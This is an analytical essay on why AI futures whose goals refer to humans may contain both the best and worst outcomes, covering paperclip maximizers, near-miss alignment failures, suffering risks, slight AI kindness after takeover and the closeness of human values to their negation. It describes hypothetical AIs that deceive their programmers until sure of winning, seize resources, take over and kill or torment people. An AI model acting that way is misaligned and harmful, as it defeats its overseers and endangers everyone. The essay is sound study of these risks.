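# Why futures that attend to humans contain both the best and worst outcomes

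## The claim, its premises and its origin

The structural claim is that, of the futures a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) could bring about, the best and the worst are mainly those in which the goals in control refer to humans. An AI whose goals never refer to people has no reason to keep them, so the future it brings about contains roughly nothing for them, good or bad. If its goals do refer to people, it has a reason to keep them in whatever condition those goals favour, which may be wonderful or terrible. Writers on AI alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend) and on the prevention of suffering developed the idea piecemeal from about 2012.

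### Optimizers and the paperclip example

The agents in this argument are optimizers. An optimizer has a goal, represented by a function $U$ that scores outcomes, and it brings about the outcome $x$ with the highest $U(x)$ in the set $R$ of outcomes it can reach. The definition allows any $U$. For the paperclip maximizer, the stock example in this literature, $U(x)$ is the number of paperclips in $x$. More intelligence makes such an agent better at getting paperclips but does not change its goal.

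Real AI systems may never resemble the paperclip maximizer. Brian Tomasik, who writes on how to reduce suffering, calls the example almost certainly too simplistic in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), because a powerful AI need not be a unified agent with a single, clearly defined goal. He still uses it because he lacks a more realistic one.

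A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. For most people who save, money is instrumental, and the house or security it buys is closer to final. The paperclip maximizer has one final goal and many instrumental ones. In a summary on the economics site Econlib (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, includes among the instrumental goals self-improvement, better material technology, control of resources, and deceiving the programmers until the AI is nearly certain of winning.

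People get in the way of such an agent even though it has nothing against them. Their bodies, their farmland and the sunlight that falls on it are all usable inputs, and in Yudkowsky's summary, sparing them means making fewer paperclips. Suppose that leaving Earth habitable would reduce the maximizer's possible output by one billionth. It then compares $N$ paperclips and no people with $N(1-10^{-9})$ paperclips and eight billion people. The second outcome scores lower because the eight billion people add nothing to the score.

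An indifferent optimizer is one whose final goal does not mention humans or their experiences. According to the wiki entry *Malignant AI failure mode*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the typical result "infrastructure profusion", the conversion of large parts of the accessible universe into equipment for some goal. How likely real AI systems are to seize resources in this way is a separate dispute. In a review written for philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini present dangerous power-seeking as likely only under certain assumptions. The structural claim takes the seizure of power as given and concerns what happens afterwards.

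### Extinction as the zero point

The argument compares outcomes against an extinction baseline, the outcome with no people and no other minds, and gives it a value of zero. Zero means only that nobody exists to be well or badly off. Extinction would still be an enormous loss for everyone now alive, and anyone who measured from the present day would put it far below their starting point.

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses the same convention, counting a predominantly happy life as +1, a predominantly unhappy one as −1 and never existing as 0. On that scale, a world with more unhappy lives than happy ones is worse than an empty world. As evidence that states below zero exist, Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illness, in which a majority rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and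 being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor concede that the patients were imagining these conditions, but several countries also allow voluntary euthanasia, and some people in such conditions choose it.

The more minds a future holds, the further its value could fall below zero. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support $10^{25}$ minds, and another that humanity could eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in misery, their suffering would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. A risk of severe suffering on this astronomical scale is called a suffering risk, or s-risk.

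Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, uses almost the same threshold under another name. He defines a hyperexistential risk as an AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The two thresholds can differ because a paperclip maximizer might create suffering minds as tools, making its universe somewhat worse than the baseline.

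### Four premises

The claim rests on four premises.

1. Indifference leaves people out. An indifferent optimizer removes people or ignores them, and its future contains little that is good or bad for minds like ours.
2. A goal that refers to people keeps them in states the AI selects. If the score depends on facts about humans or human-like minds, the optimizer has a reason to produce such minds in whichever states score highest.
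3. The best outcomes occur only if some agent aims at them.
4. The worst outcomes occur only if someone's goals single out minds like ours.

Premise 2 does not require a kind goal or cruel makers. Its proponents worry most about the near miss, an AI whose goals are close to what its makers intended but contain a flaw that changes the result. (In safety engineering, a near miss is an accident that did no harm. Here the term means an attempt that narrowly fails and does great harm as a result.) In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives an example he calls MisconfiguredMinds. People ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its notion of a happy mind is slightly off, so it fills the universe with brains that have something like severe depression or schizophrenia. A paperclip maximizer with the same resources would have no reason to build those brains.

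The third premise depends on human values being very particular. A future that people would call wonderful needs many things to be right at once, and an optimizer that is not aiming for that combination is unlikely to produce it. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, lists what has to go well even when people are trying to bring about such a future. The right group has to build the AI, know how to give it favourable values, and have a satisfying description of those values. The group may also need to settle hard questions about how the AI should make decisions.

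Premise 4 depends on the difference between incidental and optimized suffering. Incidental suffering is a by-product or a means. Optimized suffering is what an agent's goal directly rewards, so the agent increases it as far as it can. The MisconfiguredMinds universe is full of incidental suffering, but Tomasik expects its density to be vastly lower than in a universe where an error has reversed the AI's goal, so that it seeks out what people most want to avoid. On this reasoning, agents bring about the worst outcomes on purpose. The purpose need not belong to the AI that does the harm, which is why the premise refers to "someone's goals". Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that creates suffering minds only to extort another agent that cares about them, and this AI may be as indifferent to the suffering as a paperclip maximizer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*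 similarly divides s-risks into incidental ones, "agential" ones that come from intentional harm, and natural ones that no agent causes.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who find these premises plausible can still draw different conclusions from them. The weak form of the structural claim is that both extremes are possible only under human-referring goals. The middle form is that such goals account for most of the probability of each extreme. The strong form is that human-referring futures are worse on average than indifferent ones.

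The names rank the forms by how much they imply for the choice between AI designs. The order doesn't match their logical strength, because the word "only" makes the weak form stronger than the middle form. A single indifferent optimizer that reached one of the extremes by accident would refute the weak form but not the middle form. Taken literally, the weak form also implies the middle form, provided the extremes have any chance of happening. Neither form is enough to decide which kind of AI to prefer. That requires the strong form, which the four premises don't establish because they don't cover how often an attempt at a good future succeeds.

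To illustrate the gap, suppose the best outcome is worth +100, the worst −100 and extinction 0, and that only goals that refer to humans can lead to either extreme.

- Indifferent goal: 0 for certain. Average 0.
- Human-referring goal, usually sound: +100 with probability 0.6, −100 with probability 0.4. Average +20.
- Human-referring goal, usually flawed: +100 with probability 0.4, −100 with probability 0.6. Average −20.

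If AI makers are in the position described by the middle line, the weak and middle forms of the claim are true and the strong form is false. If they are in the position described by the last line, all three forms are true, even though the possible outcomes are the same.

More generally, suppose a goal that refers to humans leads to a best outcome worth $B$ with probability $p$, a worst outcome worth $-W$ with probability $q$, and otherwise something near zero. Its average value is $pB - qW$. If indifferent futures are worth zero, the strong form holds when $q/p > B/W$. For example, if the worst outcome is ten times as far from zero as the best, the strong form holds when there is more than one disaster for every ten successes. If indifferent AIs also cause suffering, so that their average is $-c$, the strong form requires $pB - qW < -c$, which is harder to satisfy.

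The ratio of $W$ to $B$ is partly a moral question, so two people who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about the strong form. Sotala and Gloor point out that a classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, counts $10^{20}$ miserable lives as being as bad as $10^{20}$ happy lives are good. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture will put $W$ far above $B$, and may accept the strong form even when $q$ is very small.

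A LessWrong commenter, replying to the post *S-risks*, described the middle form as a landscape. Most of it is a flat plain, where AIs simply kill everyone. One tall, sharp peak represents the AI that gets human values right. A pit surrounds the peak, far deeper than the peak is high, and contains many AIs that almost got those values right. The commenter would choose the plain over trying for the peak only "if the pit is more likely" than the peak. This is the strong form with its missing premise stated as a condition, but the condition is stricter than it needs to be. Because the pit is so much deeper than the peak is high, the plain could be the better choice even if the pit were somewhat less likely than the peak.

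### How the idea developed

The worry is older than most of the terms now used to discuss it. By May 2012, a draft post on LessWrong, *The AI design space near the FAI* (FAI stands for "friendly AI", one whose goals are good for people), argued that nearly friendly AIs can be more dangerous than AIs whose makers never attempted friendliness. In one of its examples, an AI that truly loves mankind concludes that mankind should be put down like a sick old dog, and releases a virus that keeps everyone in bliss until they die. This example counts against premise 2, since the AI cares about people but does not keep them alive. The post also casts doubt on premise 1. Evolution had no friendliness in it, yet it produced a species that signs treaties on whaling and spends money on endangered animals, so an AI that nobody designed to be friendly might spare people too. In the comments, one reader objected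 that people are far more likely to build an AI that simply kills them than one so close to friendly. The reader thought the argument would look much stronger as a conditional, about what happens if someone does build a nearly friendly AI.

The question came up the next year at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked. In an October 2013 discussion, MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, wanted to know how "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" are distributed around friendly ones in the space of possible minds, and how much additional effort it takes to get past them. He expected the answer to come from trying to build such systems rather than from armchair philosophy. Open Philanthropy published the transcript as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

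David Althaus explained near misses in 2014, and Tomasik later referred readers to that explanation. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which he began in May 2014 and revised until January 2019, discusses the same danger. He writes that an AI with random goals has a near-zero chance of accidentally creating suffering humans, because the things it would make, such as paperclips, are so unlike people. The chance is also low for an AI under secure human control, since people would notice the problem and fix it. It may be highest for an AI that has goals close to human values and that humans fail to control. Here Tomasik asserts premises 1 and 2 for one kind of suffering. He did not assert premise 1 for suffering in general, and his rough estimates in the same essay attribute a large amount of it to a typical rogue AI.

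Lukas Gloor's paper of June 2016 sorts bad outcomes into three groups: AIs that carry out their makers' bad goals, near misses, and uncontrolled AIs. Gloor states premise 2 most plainly, describing a near miss that fills the universe with "miserable creatures" because conditions meant to be good for them turn out to be bad. He hedges on premise 1, saying that near misses "may be worse" than uncontrolled AI and that uncontrolled AI could still cause suffering through its worker robots and simulations. He also qualifies premise 3, since a lucky civilization might reach utopia by some other path. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (September 2016), by Althaus and Gloor, makes the general point that survival does not always mean utopia. It adds that outcomes in which humans die out could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain, which also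 qualifies premise 1.

Sotala and Gloor brought the near miss into an academic journal in 2017, under Bostrom's term "flawed realization". They write that small changes to a recipe for utopia "may lead to a future with much more ..." than a superintelligence with completely alien goals would produce. This claim relies on premise 2 and leans towards the strong form. The "may" is important, though, because the same paper lists indifference among the routes to mass suffering. They also regard premise 3 as a reason for modest aims, because successful alignment may require getting a very large number of details right, while a goal that only avoids mass suffering looks much easier to specify.

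Yudkowsky's page, first published on the reference site Arbital and last revised in December 2017, is the clearest source for premises 1 and 4. He argues that most simple goals imply rearranging the universe in a way that "merely kills us", whereas a fate worse than death requires an AI that specifically wants or identifies very bad outcomes. He concludes that such catastrophes seem to be small targets, "and we sure hope so". He does not commit to the strong form on this page. He wants AI designs kept well away from these targets because hitting one would be so bad, even if the chance is tiny.

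Tomasik's essay on near misses, from 2018 or later, combines most of these ideas. He plots the risk of a near miss against the amount of alignment research humanity does. With no research, the risk is basically zero because nobody has pointed the AI towards human values. The risk peaks somewhere in between and returns to zero with perfect research. He also accepts a version of premise 3, since he thinks no AI would optimize for happiness without alignment work.

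Tomasik does not commit to the strong form of the claim. A near-miss AI might have absorbed enough of human values to avoid the worst agonies, which a paperclip maximizer would simulate if doing so were useful. It might also misunderstand sentience so badly that it created few sentient minds. But a reversed goal could be so devastating that even a fairly low probability of it would outweigh everything else. According to Vinding, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, Tomasik puts the probability that AI under human control would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI at 52 percent.

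## What it means for a goal to refer to humans

According to Premise 2, an AI whose goals refer to people has a reason to produce human-like minds in whichever states score highest under those goals. Such goals can be very different. An AI might want everyone to be happy, everyone to suffer, or the population to be as large as possible. Wanting as many smiles as possible seems to be another example, but the AI may be able to produce smiles without people.

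### Reference, care and existence

A human-referring goal is a final goal whose score depends on facts about humans or human-like minds, whether or not pursuing it is good for them. Formally, each outcome $x$ consists of $h(x)$, the facts about humans and human-like minds, and $r(x)$, all other facts. A goal $U$ refers to humans if changing only $h(x)$ can change the score, that is, if there are two outcomes $x$ and $y$ such that $r(x) = r(y)$ but $U(x) \neq U(y)$.

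The paperclip maximizer fails this test. If the number of paperclips stays fixed, making people happy or miserable leaves the score unchanged.

A torturer's goal refers to people as much as a nurse's does, so caring about people, in the ordinary sense, takes more than reference. The score also has to rise when people's lives go better by their own standards and fall when they go worse.

Neither reference nor care guarantees that anyone exists. Suppose the score is a sum. A person in state $s$ adds $u(s)$ to it and uses up $c(s)$ units of resources, and each unit spent on something else adds $a$. The optimizer has a reason to keep people only if, for some state $s$,

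$$\frac{u(s)}{c(s)} > a$$

and it then puts everyone in the state with the highest ratio. For the paperclip maximizer $u(s)$ is always zero and $a$ is positive, so the condition fails. It also fails for some goals that do refer to people, whenever the best-scoring human state is worth less than another use of the same resources. Premise 2 is therefore too broad as it stands. It holds for human-referring goals that meet this condition.

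Even then, the premise refers only to "such minds", which need not be the people alive now. If an AI can make new people who score higher per unit of resources, it has a reason to use the existing ones as material. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that an AI could end up with preferences about humans because humans were so prominent in its training. But he suspects that on reflection it would endorse something less specific than how the people now alive fare.

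### Which goals keep people

A goal that rewards the number of people alive is among the goals that most reliably keep people in existence. An optimizer with this goal needs bodies or minds that pass whatever test of being alive its makers wrote, and gains nothing by making them comfortable. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, an essay about how to warn political and business leaders of the dangers of AI, argues that preventing extinction is a far simpler safety target than human flourishing, and that an AI could obey a command to keep humans alive while trapping them in an unbearable existence.

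Preservation goals reward keeping people as they are, so the outcome depends on which features count. An AI that has to preserve people's bodies might boil the oceans and keep the survivors in shelters, a possibility Greenblatt considers. An AI that has to preserve only the information in people's brains could fully achieve its goal by scanning everyone and storing the files without ever running them, even if nobody remained alive.

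An AI with a welfare goal keeps human-like minds as long as good lives score better than anything else it could do with the resources, but it may not keep humans. If the goal counts all happiness equally, and the AI can design minds that are happier than people and need fewer resources, it has a reason to replace people with them. Counting only human happiness removes that reason, but the AI then needs a definition of "human", and it has a reason to look for whatever meets that definition with the fewest resources.

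A goal of giving people what they want requires somebody who wants something. The AI can raise its score by changing the world to fit people's wishes or by changing people so that they wish for things that are easy to supply. The danger remains even if the AI leaves their wishes alone. Gloor imagines that the makers of the first superintelligence instruct it to give every living human control of a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what they do there. Some of the new owners are psychopaths or are amused by seeing others hurt. The AI has done exactly what its makers asked, but what happens to the victims depends on other people's goals.

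An AI whose goal is to harm people can't get rid of them, because it needs victims. Gloor's example is an AI built by people who want to punish an outgroup, such as religious fundamentalists who want to punish sinners. An error that inverts a kind goal could also produce such an AI. Premise 2 fully applies to harmful goals, since $u(s)$ is positive for the states that people most want to avoid.

Proxies are harder to classify. A proxy is something measurable that usually accompanies what the makers want, such as smiles or approving feedback. Suppose an AI's goal is to maximize smiles. If we apply the test by removing the minds behind the faces while keeping every smiling shape in the universe fixed, the score doesn't change. Strictly speaking, then, the goal doesn't refer to humans, even if its makers were thinking only of humans. While the AI is weak, people are its best source of smiles,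 and it may treat them well. Once it can print smiling masks with fewer resources than it takes to feed people, it has no more use for people than a paperclip maximizer does.

A reader who replied to Greenblatt's notes expects something similar from nearly every AI that takes over with some trace of human-related goals. Such an AI would simulate "low fidelity humans" who constantly praise its work. That future is worth zero or less, depending on how detailed the replicas are. A recording feels nothing, but a simulation good enough to work out how a real person would respond might feel something, and the AI would have no reason to check. Replicas could also satisfy some harmful goals without hurting anyone. For example, an AI that has to maximize screams could play them through loudspeakers.

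The clearest exception to premise 2 is a compassionate goal. An AI that minimizes human suffering can reach the lowest possible amount by making sure there are no humans. No human state raises its score and most lower it, so the condition for keeping people fails even if the AI has no other use for the resources. The AI in the 2012 LessWrong draft puts mankind down like a sick dog for much the same reason.

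Tomasik's near-miss essay on the Reducing Suffering website describes a human version. Anthony, an animal advocate, persuades Briana to care about animals. She notices how much misery there is in the wild, decides that the best way to reduce it is to have less wilderness, and campaigns to reduce wild-animal habitats. Anthony is horrified, because by his standards this is worse than if she had taken up something unrelated to animals, such as stamp collecting.

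Adding a rule that people must stay alive would not fix the goal of minimizing suffering. The AI would look for the way to keep people alive with the least suffering, and people in permanent dreamless sleep would not suffer.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the outcomes of these goals can differ. An AI has 100 units of resources to spend on paperclips or on three kinds of lives.

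- A flourishing person is worth +1 and costs 1 unit.
- A barely maintained person is worth −0.1 and costs 0.2 units.
- A tormented person is worth −1 and costs 1 unit.

The values measure how good each life is for the person living it, with nonexistence at zero. Paperclips are worth nothing to anyone. Under each goal, the AI either spends the whole budget on whatever scores highest per unit or spends none of it on people.

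| Goal | What the AI makes | People | Total value for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | Paperclips | 0 | 0 |
| Welfare | Flourishing people | 100 | +100 |
| Headcount | Barely maintained people | 500 | −50 |
| Inverted welfare | Tormented people | 100 | −100 |
| Least suffering | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

Under the welfare goal, each unit of resources adds 1 to the score if the AI uses it on flourishing people, subtracts 0.5 if it goes to barely maintained people and subtracts 1 if it goes to tormented people. The inverted goal reverses these signs, so torment scores best. Under the headcount goal, a unit supports one flourishing person, one tormented person or five barely maintained people. With 100 units, the AI therefore makes $100/0.2 = 500$ barely maintained people, whose lives are worth $500 \times (-0.1) = -50$ in total.

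The last row also depends on the assumption that even a flourishing life contains some pain. Otherwise, 100 flourishing people would score the same as no people, and the AI would have no reason to prefer either.

The welfare goal and its inverse reach the two extremes by construction, because one selects the highest total the budget allows and the other selects the lowest. The results for the headcount and least-suffering goals are more informative. The headcount goal takes the AI halfway to the worst outcome even though it contains no malice. The least-suffering goal is motivated by compassion, but its outcome for people is the same as that of a goal to make paperclips.

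In general, the headcount result equals $100v/c$, where $v$ is the value of the kind of life that takes the fewest resources to maintain and $c$ is the number of units it takes. If a barely maintained life were worth +0.1, the same 500 people would bring the total to +50. If it were worth −0.1 but took only 0.1 units, the AI would make 1,000 of them and reach −100, as bad as tormenting 100 people on purpose. So a headcount goal produces a bad future only if the way of keeping someone alive that uses the fewest resources gives them a life not worth living. Nobody knows whether that would be true of lives designed by a superintelligence.

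The equal and opposite values of flourishing (+1) and torment (−1) are assumptions, as is the equal amount of resources each takes to produce. If torment counted as −10, the result for inverted welfare would be −1,000, and the rest of the table would stay the same. Averaging the rows would be a mistake because the example doesn't include how likely an AI is to have each goal.

### Good goals with a flaw

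Tomasik and Gloor worry about cases where people ask an AI for something good. The AI has its own estimate $\hat{u}(s)$ of how good each state is, and it fills the universe with the state that has the highest $\hat{u}(s)/c(s)$. Its choice doesn't depend on how good that state really is for the people in it.

In Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds, the AI has a mistaken idea of a happy mind. Suppose that in the 100-unit example it values a certain kind of mind at +1, but these minds have severe anxiety that makes their lives worth −0.3. The AI builds 100 of them, for a total of −30. This is well above −100 because the suffering is incidental. But the AI has no reason to stop, since by its own measure the total is +100.

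According to Tomasik, concern for animals might make this outcome worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by a crude estimate an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Many animal advocates value a cow at more than one twenty-eighth of a human, so by their standards a universe of misconfigured cows would contain more suffering than a universe of misconfigured humans. Persuading an AI's makers to include cows would therefore increase the suffering a mistake could cause. Someone who cared only about preventing suffering would avoid this particular risk, because they would never ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds.

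The "miserable creatures" in Gloor's paper suffer because programming mistakes, loopholes or side effects have made their living conditions bad. The AI's goal also has no upper limit. If a million such creatures were enough to fully satisfy the goal, the same mistake would do far less damage.

Gloor adds that an AI could care about human-like minds properly and still do harm because it has mistaken beliefs about the world or a bad way of making decisions.

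An AI capable of building minds across galaxies could presumably tell that they were miserable, and Tomasik accepts that it would eventually understand what people had intended. But he worries that it might not care. If its goal rewards minds that match a flawed description, learning that people meant something else gives it no reason to change anything. This makes the two examples coherent but doesn't make them likely, and Tomasik describes MisconfiguredMinds as overly simplistic.

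Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give several milder examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one, a superintelligence has almost every human value but lacks a preference for novelty, so it steers towards a future in which the same "best" day repeats forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could install everything except novelty could almost certainly have kept the AI from acting until they had finished. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example to show that a single missing value can ruin a future.

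An endlessly repeated day is an enormous loss compared with everything people might have achieved, but it may be quite good compared with the extinction baseline, because the people in it are having a good day. The example is therefore better evidence for premise 3, that the best outcomes occur only if some agent aims at them, than for the idea that near misses are worse than extinction.

In another example, an AI picks up drives somewhat like curiosity and conservationism, which observers might call humane. After taking over, the AI spends most of its resources on its strange version of curiosity, perhaps without being conscious, and preserves a version of humanity that it has edited to suit its tastes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with what people might do to nature. Given the chance, even keen conservationists might remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that cause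 agony, and a species that wanted to survive unaltered would not welcome this kind of conservation.

These examples all involve only part of human values. The supplement distinguishes that from having all of them at a low weight, and the difference affects how much good slight care would do. Let $V$ stand for human values in full and $A$ for whatever else the AI wants. If the AI's goal is $A + \varepsilon V$, with $\varepsilon$ very small, then $V$ determines how the AI uses any resources it doesn't need for $A$, and people might do well as a result. If the goal contains only some components of $V$, no amount of leftover resources will supply the missing ones.

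Yudkowsky and Soares think people could in principle build an AI whose goal refers to human values indirectly, without listing every component of them, by motivating it to do what people mean. That would still require the right notion of "humanity" and of what humanity is trying to do. They doubt that today's training methods could produce such an AI.

### Whether slight care would be enough

An AI might be almost entirely indifferent to people and still care about them very slightly. Some writers think such slight care would probably keep people alive, and perhaps leave them tolerably well off, because sparing them takes so few resources. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could use less than a trillionth of its resources to protect itself from humanity and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience.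 If an AI gains so little by killing people, a tiny preference in either direction could decide whether it does.

Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI that plans to use the resources of distant galaxies would lose well under a billionth of them to such a delay. It would lose more by leaving the Earth itself in good condition, though probably still under a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might use only a trillionth.

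Greenblatt thinks an AI that cares slightly about people might still fail to keep them alive. An impatient AI might consider a month's delay a large loss. Several AIs racing each other might be unable to agree to slow down. An AI might also never get around to something so unimportant to it, as often happens in human organizations. He guesses that there is an 85 percent chance that an AI that has taken over would have a small motivation to keep people alive, either for their own sake or because someone else would reward it for doing so. He puts the chance that this motivation exists and is enough to keep them alive at about 70 percent. He calls the exercise low-effort and very speculative.

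That motivation would not protect people during the takeover, when killing them might be useful. Greenblatt still expects about half of all living people to die from all causes if misaligned AIs take over. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects a more extreme outcome, either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back.

The argument that AIs would care about humans at all rests largely on the example of humans themselves. People spend more than a millionth of their resources protecting the interests of creatures that have no power over them. Evolution didn't select for this kindness, but it takes so few resources that evolution had little reason to remove it. A mind with many loosely connected preferences has many chances to include a little kindness. AI companies also train their systems on human writing and reward them for behaving kindly. Since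 humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, it seems overconfident to insist that AIs would be a million times less kind.

The way people treat monkeys also shows how little kindness can achieve. This example came up in the debate over MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to AI as an extinction threat. People spend money on protecting monkeys, probably more than a billionth of what they have, but they have also taken most of the monkeys' land. If AIs treated humanity the same way, some people would survive, but humanity would lose most of what it had. Defenders of the extinction view added that nothing guarantees an AI would be even that kind.

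There is a further problem in moving from slight care to a slight share of resources. Suppose an AI has 100 units and spends $y$ of them on people. If its score is $(100 - y) + \varepsilon y$, with $\varepsilon$ less than 1, it does best by setting $y = 0$. People get nothing, however close $\varepsilon$ is to 1, because every unit does more good elsewhere by the AI's standards. If its score is instead $\ln(100 - y) + \varepsilon \ln y$, it sets

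$$y = \frac{100\,\varepsilon}{1 + \varepsilon}$$

and with $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$ people get about a billionth of the budget. The logarithm means that each additional unit matters less than the one before, so it becomes worthwhile to spend a little on something else. Slight care therefore helps people if the AI's other desires have diminishing returns of this kind, or if the AI puts a specific price on harming those who already exist.

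The reader who expected praise from low-fidelity humans also gave an example of such a tradeoff. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for each living person it kills, gains 10 points for each star it gives to people, and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, as much as it would gain from using eight million stars. It would therefore give up a great deal to keep people alive, but it would never give them a star to use as they like. People would have about as much as they needed to live, and the AI would take the rest of the universe. The reader sees only about a 1 percent chance that AIs would care about people because of preferences they got from training.

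Yudkowsky and Soares accept for the sake of argument that an AI might spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", but they say an AI could interpret this phrase in many ways.

- It grants any wish that anyone makes, and humanity ends the first time somebody wishes for that.
- It separates people so that they can't kill each other and gives them limited wishes, with which all but the most careful ruin their minds or their lives.
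- It builds a small habitable world and satisfies everyone's apparent preferences, including those for spite and vengeance.
- It governs people by the values of the 2020s forever.
- It lets people grow and change, but pushes the changes towards its own tastes.
- It counts nearly all life forms as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.
- It moves everyone's digitized brain into a simulation and leaves them alone, and the first people to master the simulation become permanent dictators.

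They offer these as illustrations, since they think an AI probably wouldn't pick up such a preference in the first place. If it did, its other preferences would distort this one. They conclude that caring about people in the right way is a small target, and that narrowly missing it is likely to be catastrophic.

According to a footnote in the supplement, if an AI picked up small preferences from whatever concepts appeared in its training data, it would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven. Hoping for a little kindness therefore requires a reason to think an AI would absorb the ideas people like more readily than the ones that horrify them. The amount of kindness in human writing is not such a reason, though training that rewards kind behaviour might be.

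Those who put more faith in slight care reply that ordinary kindness doesn't work like a badly worded wish, because someone who wants to help a stranger usually asks what the stranger wants and tries something else if the stranger objects. An AI that cared this way wouldn't need a complete theory of human values to discover that people don't want to die. This is a good answer to the readings on the list that people would reject at once, such as the one that lets a single wish destroy everyone, but it is weaker against gradual changes. People might agree to each small step and end up somewhere they would have refused to go at the start, and an AI that asked only about the next step would not notice.

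The argument from cost shows that whether people survive a takeover by an AI with strange goals could depend on a very small preference. It doesn't show that they would live well, which requires the AI to care about what people themselves want and to have no stronger preference about people that gets in the way. The argument about the narrow target shows that an AI can refer to people, and even care about them in some sense, without giving them good lives. But this doesn't make good lives improbable, because a list of seven bad readings of a phrase is no evidence about how often a trained AI would adopt each one, and training doesn't choose among readings at random.

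None of the seven readings comes close to the worst outcome in the worked example, because in none of them is anyone maximizing suffering. The worlds of spite and dictatorship could still be terrible to live in, and in several of the others people die out or live diminished lives. Greenblatt reaches a similar view of AIs whose goals involve humans because humans were prominent in training. He thinks the results could be somewhat worse than nothing, though probably much less bad than optimized suffering.

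The amount at stake also depends on whom the AI cares about. If it cares slightly about the people now alive, their number limits what it can do for them or to them, at least until they have descendants. If it cares slightly about human-like minds in general, even a small share of resources is vast. Tens of millions of galaxies, with about a hundred billion stars each, contain at least $10^{18}$ stars. A billionth of that is a billion stars, and the AI could use all of them to support minds whose lives were good or bad according to its own idea of what a person is.

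## Why a description of the best future also identifies the worst

In Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds, an AI fills the universe with miserable creatures because it misunderstands happiness. An AI that understood happiness perfectly would avoid that mistake, but it would also know what makes a life terrible.

Let $V$ be a function that scores how good each outcome is according to human values. To find the best outcome within reach, an AI needs $V$ and a search procedure that compares outcomes and keeps the one with the higher score. If someone changes "higher" to "lower", the same procedure finds the worst outcome. Putting a minus sign in front of $V$ has the same effect, because maximizing $-V$ minimizes $V$. A chess program that can find the strongest move can find the weakest one in the same way.

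Reversing a paperclip maximizer's goal changes much less for people. Under the reversed goal, the best universe has no paperclips, and people might still die because they could make some. Both futures are worth about zero to people, whereas reversing $V$ in the earlier 100-unit example takes the total from +100 to −100.

It is hard to see how an AI could learn only the good half of $V$. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's page about hyperexistential risk points out that values are comparisons. To learn whether somebody values being free of pain, an AI has to compare that with being in pain, so it learns about both.

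A description of value may not be equally accurate about the best and worst futures, though. Suppose an AI learns an approximation of $V$ from people's choices between ordinary lives and slightly better ones. It would have to extrapolate to score extreme torment, and the outcome it scores lowest might be strange but harmless. An AI that knows enough to build a utopia can probably recognize ordinary misery, but it may not be able to identify the worst possible outcome.

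An AI can also know $V$ without having $V$ as a goal. A paperclip maximizer that deceives its programmers has to predict what will please or alarm them, so it may know a lot about human values without wanting to satisfy or violate them. $V$ is dangerous only if it determines what the AI does or another agent uses it against the AI.

### How little it takes to describe the opposite

Kolmogorov complexity gives a precise sense in which $V$ and $-V$ are close together. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of $x$. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A list of the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. Human values presumably also have high complexity.

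Anyone who has the shortest program for $V$ can turn it into a program for $-V$ by adding an instruction to multiply the result by −1. If that addition is $c$ bits long, then

$$K(-V) \le K(V) + c.$$

The constant $c$ depends on the programming language but not on $V$, so it stays small even if $V$ takes millions of bits to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that a contrived language can make constants like this one as large as its designer wants, so they restrict their results to languages in which basic operations, including negation, can be written as short programs.

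Occam's razor tells people to prefer simpler hypotheses. One formal version of it gives each possible goal $U$ a weight of $2^{-K(U)}$, so that every extra bit halves the weight. From the first inequality,

$$2^{-K(-V)} \ge 2^{-c} \cdot 2^{-K(V)}.$$

If $c$ is 10 bits, $-V$ has at least 1/1,024 of the weight of $V$, while a distorted version of $V$ that takes 1,000 extra bits to describe has only $2^{-1000}$ of the weight of $V$. By this measure, human values are much closer to their exact opposite than to a complicated distortion of them.

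Partial reversals are also close. If $V$ is a sum of 100 parts, it takes about 7 more bits to say which part to reverse, so each single reversal has less weight than the full one. But the 100 single reversals together weigh nearly as much as the full one.

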